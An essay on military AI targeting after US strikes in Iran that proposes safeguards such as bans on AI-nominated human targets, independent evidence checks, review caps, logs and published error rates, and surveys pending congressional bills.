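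What a model does matters more than where it runs. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon's chief AI officer swore in a court declaration that xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used for strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours. In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues call decision-support systems "understudied, under-addressed and unregulated". They want contracts to specify which military uses are allowed.

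The table sets out eight possible rules. The costs are rough estimates for a staff reviewing planned targets.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Who could verify it | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI nomination of individual people | Software mistakes civilians for fighters | Auditors who can see the software and the requests | High against armed groups, low against regular armies |
| Confirmation from an independent source | Reviewers check the same record that misled the software | Auditors who trace evidence to its origin | Minutes with a recent image, perhaps days without one |
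| A date on each piece of evidence | Staff treat an old observation as current | Anyone who can open the target folder | Seconds |
| A cap on nominations per reviewer | Reviewers have too little time | Auditors with logs and staff rosters | High unless the force adds reviewers |
| False targets on the list | Reviewers approve without looking | A test office outside the command | About 2% more files, with one false target per fifty real ones |
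| Preserved logs | Nobody can reconstruct a decision | Inspectors general, courts and Congress | Almost none |
| Published error rates | Commanders and voters do not know how often strikes are wrong | Outside experts with access to a sample of cases | None before a strike |
| Enough civilian-protection staff | Nobody has the job of looking for civilians | Congress, through budgets and staff numbers | Little if they work alongside planners |

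### No machine-made lists of people

Under the first rule, analysts could still use a model to translate messages or find reports about a man they had already identified. They could not use it to search a population and produce a list of suspects, as Lavender did in Gaza.

Such lists are risky because fighters are rare in most populations. Suppose 30,000 of 2.3 million people are fighters, and the software correctly marks 90% of the fighters and clears 99% of everyone else. It marks 27,000 fighters but also 22,700 civilians, so about 46% of the people on the list are civilians. Software that searches for missile stores among millions of ordinary buildings has the same problem. But a new photograph can sometimes show what a building is for, whereas membership of an armed group is usually invisible.

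The rule would also have to cover homes that software nominates as targets because of who lives there. Otherwise analysts could avoid it by asking for addresses instead of names.

The ban might have made little difference on the first day in Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the day's strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Staff don't need software to suggest a head of state as a target. Against fighters without uniforms, staff would have to build each case by hand and could attack far fewer people. That is a real military disadvantage, although the purpose of the ban is also to prevent mass nomination of targets on thin evidence.

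US law does not come close to such a ban. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told the armed services committees in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law does not clearly stop even AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person "without real human control".

### Evidence from elsewhere, with a date

A rule on independent confirmation would require a second source before anyone could approve a target nomination. Defense One (2026) reported in March that, at Minab, Central Command apparently failed to check the Defense Intelligence Agency's data against that of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. The check would have helped only if the second agency had made its own observations of the site, so each entry needs a record of who first observed the fact and how.

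For a moving truck, the drone's own video could count as the second source if analysts can identify the truck from it. Requiring another aircraft would often mean losing the target.

Showing dates takes less work, but the software has to show the reviewer when someone last observed a building's use. If it shows when the file was last saved, and a clerk corrects the spelling of the building's name in January 2026, the record may look new even though nobody has examined the building since 2012.

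A date alone may not change what people do, since staff at Minab reportedly ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The software could instead hold a target back until someone opens a recent image and records what it shows. If 300 of 1,000 targets had old evidence, 20 analysts could check them in two and a half hours. That is a small delay for buildings that have stood in the same place for decades.

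### Central Command's new checks

Central Command has already adopted some of these ideas. The Yeshiva World, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the school strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more open-source intelligence, such as public websites and commercial images, and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

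It makes sense to use AI this way because it can compare thousands of records without getting tired. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said that people had missed subtle changes of a kind that AI would probably catch. But they said this in March, before reporters learned of the analysts' 2019 note, and a better image-recognition model would not have moved that note into the main database.

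As with human reviewers, a second AI check adds little if it uses the same database as the first, even if another company built the model. The original model might catch an error in that database if staff gave it a photograph from the day before and left out its first answer. Central Command's use of public sources is therefore more valuable than a second model alone, though an enemy could create a website for a nonexistent school.

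Testers could measure how independent the two checks are. Suppose they run both on 1,000 civilian buildings, and each check wrongly labels 100 as military. If the errors are unrelated, the second check should repeat only about 10 of the first one's 100 mistakes. If it repeats 70, the checks share a weakness, and their agreement is much weaker evidence that a target is military than it would be if their errors were unrelated. Testing each check separately would not reveal this, because each would have a 10% error rate in either case.

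The new warnings may also make staff less careful. Before the strike, some at Central Command reportedly trusted Maven to flag outdated information. Now that it has tools for doing so, they have more reason to assume that information is current when no warning appears. The command has published no figures on how many bad targets the new checks catch or how many false alarms they raise. Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that bad intelligence will lead to deadly errors.

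### Time to look, and proof of looking

Capping nominations is the most direct way to protect review time. If commanders decide that a planned target needs 30 minutes of review, an officer can review 16 in an eight-hour shift, so a force that wants to strike 1,000 targets in a day needs 63 reviewers.

Commanders could evade the cap by appointing untrained clerks as reviewers, so the rule would also need to define who qualifies. A reviewer could leave a file open for half an hour and learn nothing from it.

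False targets, like the bakery in the earlier thought experiment, would show whether reviewers use the time. Airport security services already use a similar method. Their software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A military version would need a reliable way to remove the false targets before they reached a weapon. Until staff trusted that mechanism, they could run the test in exercises, although reviewers would then know that no lives were at stake.

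The test also needs enough false targets. A team that catches 16 of 20 has a measured rate of 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If it catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. A command could combine results from several months to get a useful figure without putting too many false targets on any one list.

### Records and error rates

A useful log would record the model's version, the request, the sources the model used and its answer. It would also record which files the reviewer opened, for how long, and why the reviewer accepted or rejected the target. The unit that carries out the strikes should not be able to delete or change these entries.

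Several proposals in Congress include parts of this. Just Security reports that Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions, and that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require audits of high-consequence AI. The Senate committee's defence bill would create a repository for failures of autonomous weapons and military AI. But most of the reporting rules concern technical failures, and few specifically cover harm to civilians or people's overreliance on the software. If a program accurately passes on a wrong label from a database and an officer approves it, the repository might record no failure.

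Commanders could use error rates to check whether the rest of the system works. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive its ban on certain autonomous weapons only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the weapon's error rate was no higher than a trained person's. That comparison is sensible for a single decision but can mislead when software also increases the number of decisions. Staff who strike 100 targets with a 5% error rate strike five wrong targets. If AI helps them strike 1,000 targets with a 4% error rate, they strike 40 wrong targets. The military should publish the number of errors as well as the rate.

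It would first have to find them, which means investigating a random sample of strikes, not only those that journalists discover. Detailed results could also help an enemy. If the software rarely recognizes tanks in snow, an enemy who knows this will move them in snow. The Pentagon could publish overall figures and give the details to Congress.

The offices that might verify such figures have become weaker. Arms Control Association reports that the Senate bill would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that military AI works as expected, while the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration has also fired inspectors general.

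### People whose job is to look for civilians

The United States has tried the last rule in the table. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm by planning attacks more thoroughly, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Their claim can't be tested, and some of them may have worked on the programme.

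In 2018 Congress required the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to develop training and doctrine. That requirement is still in place, but most of the staff are gone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the administration wanted to close the center but needed Congress to change the law first. The center could stay open without enough people, so Congress would also have to check staff numbers.

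If 200 of 1,000 planned targets stood near homes and each of those needed an hour of specialist work, 25 specialists could finish in one eight-hour shift. The delay would be small because they could work while other staff chose weapons and routes, but they would need the power to hold a target back.

### What Congress is considering

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a congressional hearing on military AI and human rights on 16 September. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or an AI supplier. The witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The commission does not write laws, so any new rules are more likely to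 come through the annual defence bill.

The House and Senate versions approach the problem differently. Section 1524 of the House bill would extend the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to targeting aids, and it explicitly covers target development and the choice of weapons. It would require rules on audits, testing, training and human intervention, but the Pentagon would write the details. Section 1502 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

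Section 1647 of the Senate bill is more detailed and covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It would divide systems into two tiers according to how much human judgment they need to limit the risk to people. Staff would also learn to question and override the software. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly added language to keep people in charge of lethal force. The bill defines ultimate human responsibility as being able to supervise and stop the system, comply with the law and understand the circumstances in which the weapon operates.

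An officer could meet most of this definition and still approve a target in 20 seconds. Just Security finds that the proposals do not address the pace of AI-assisted operations or adequately cover target nomination. None of the Senate bills systematically requires the military to assess, before using an AI system, how it might harm civilians. Requirements for logs and incident reports have a fair chance of becoming law, but neither version appears to include a cap on nominations or a ban on nominating people as targets.

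Even the milder provisions were still unsettled in the autumn. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate version had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). A week later the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress to include strong AI safeguards in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Negotiators from both chambers normally agree on a final text in December or January.

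### What Trump and Xi said

International commitments are even vaguer. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

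US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. The public therefore has a general phrase in China's account and Bessent's description of a more specific promise.

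Even a signed version of Bessent's promise would leave most of the problem unsolved. The Israeli officer who described himself as a stamp of approval was involved in every decision he made, so a useful agreement would have to say what people must check. Each government would also need a way to check the other's compliance, but neither is likely to show the other its targeting logs.

### Objections from people who fight wars

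Waiting to confirm a target can get people killed. For example, a launcher might be 20 minutes from firing at a barracks that holds 200 soldiers, while confirmation from a second source takes an hour. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that there is a serious case for military AI because it handles information faster than any human team. Hegseth's January strategy goes much further, declaring in a passage quoted by Tillipman that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

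For an urgent threat such as the launcher, an officer should be able to act on the evidence available, but must record why the check could not wait and explain the decision afterwards. This exception should not cover a building that planners have had on file for years. Commanders might start calling everything urgent, so somebody outside the command should count the exceptions.

Speed also has less military value than the number of strikes suggests. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who testified at the September hearing, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. This weakens the claim that hitting more targets faster is worth almost any risk, though it does not prove that a slower campaign would have gone better.

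Opponents may not adopt the same rules. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be very different. He is probably right about procedures that take days for each target. But many targets in such a war would be ships, aircraft and missile launchers, which a ban on nominating people would not affect. Better evidence also has military value whatever the enemy does, because it helps a force avoid wasting missiles on the wrong targets, such as schools. A strict cap on nominations is harder to defend, because a force short of trained reviewers could miss chances to strike that its enemy would take.

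Commanders also need discretion because no rule anticipates every battle. A senior commander could be allowed to waive a rule by name and with a written reason. Frequent waivers would show either that the rule was badly written or that commanders were avoiding it, and a log would help tell which. Congress could also set expiry dates, so a restriction written for a weak model would lapse unless lawmakers renewed it. That would ease the worry about slow lawmakers that retired General Bill Bender raised in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

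### How the cloud could help

Central systems make several of these rules easier to apply. More than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), which has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Defense One. If staff work through one central service, engineers can add evidence dates for everyone at once and keep all the logs in one place. With hundreds of separate copies on laptops and vehicles, engineers would have to update each machine and collect its records, and some machines might be out of contact for weeks.

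Central logs would also help when someone discovers a bad record. If an analyst learns that a building listed as a barracks is now a clinic, staff could find every target list that used the old entry and cancel any pending strikes. They could also look for other buildings whose labels came from the same out-of-date survey.

The logs would have to cover the targeting software as well as the language model, because a supplier such as OpenAI may see only the requests sent to its model. An office outside the command should hold a copy of the logs, or the people under investigation could control the evidence. Centralization also means a bad update could affect every headquarters on the same day. Engineers could reduce that risk by trying each update on a small group first and keeping the previous version ready.
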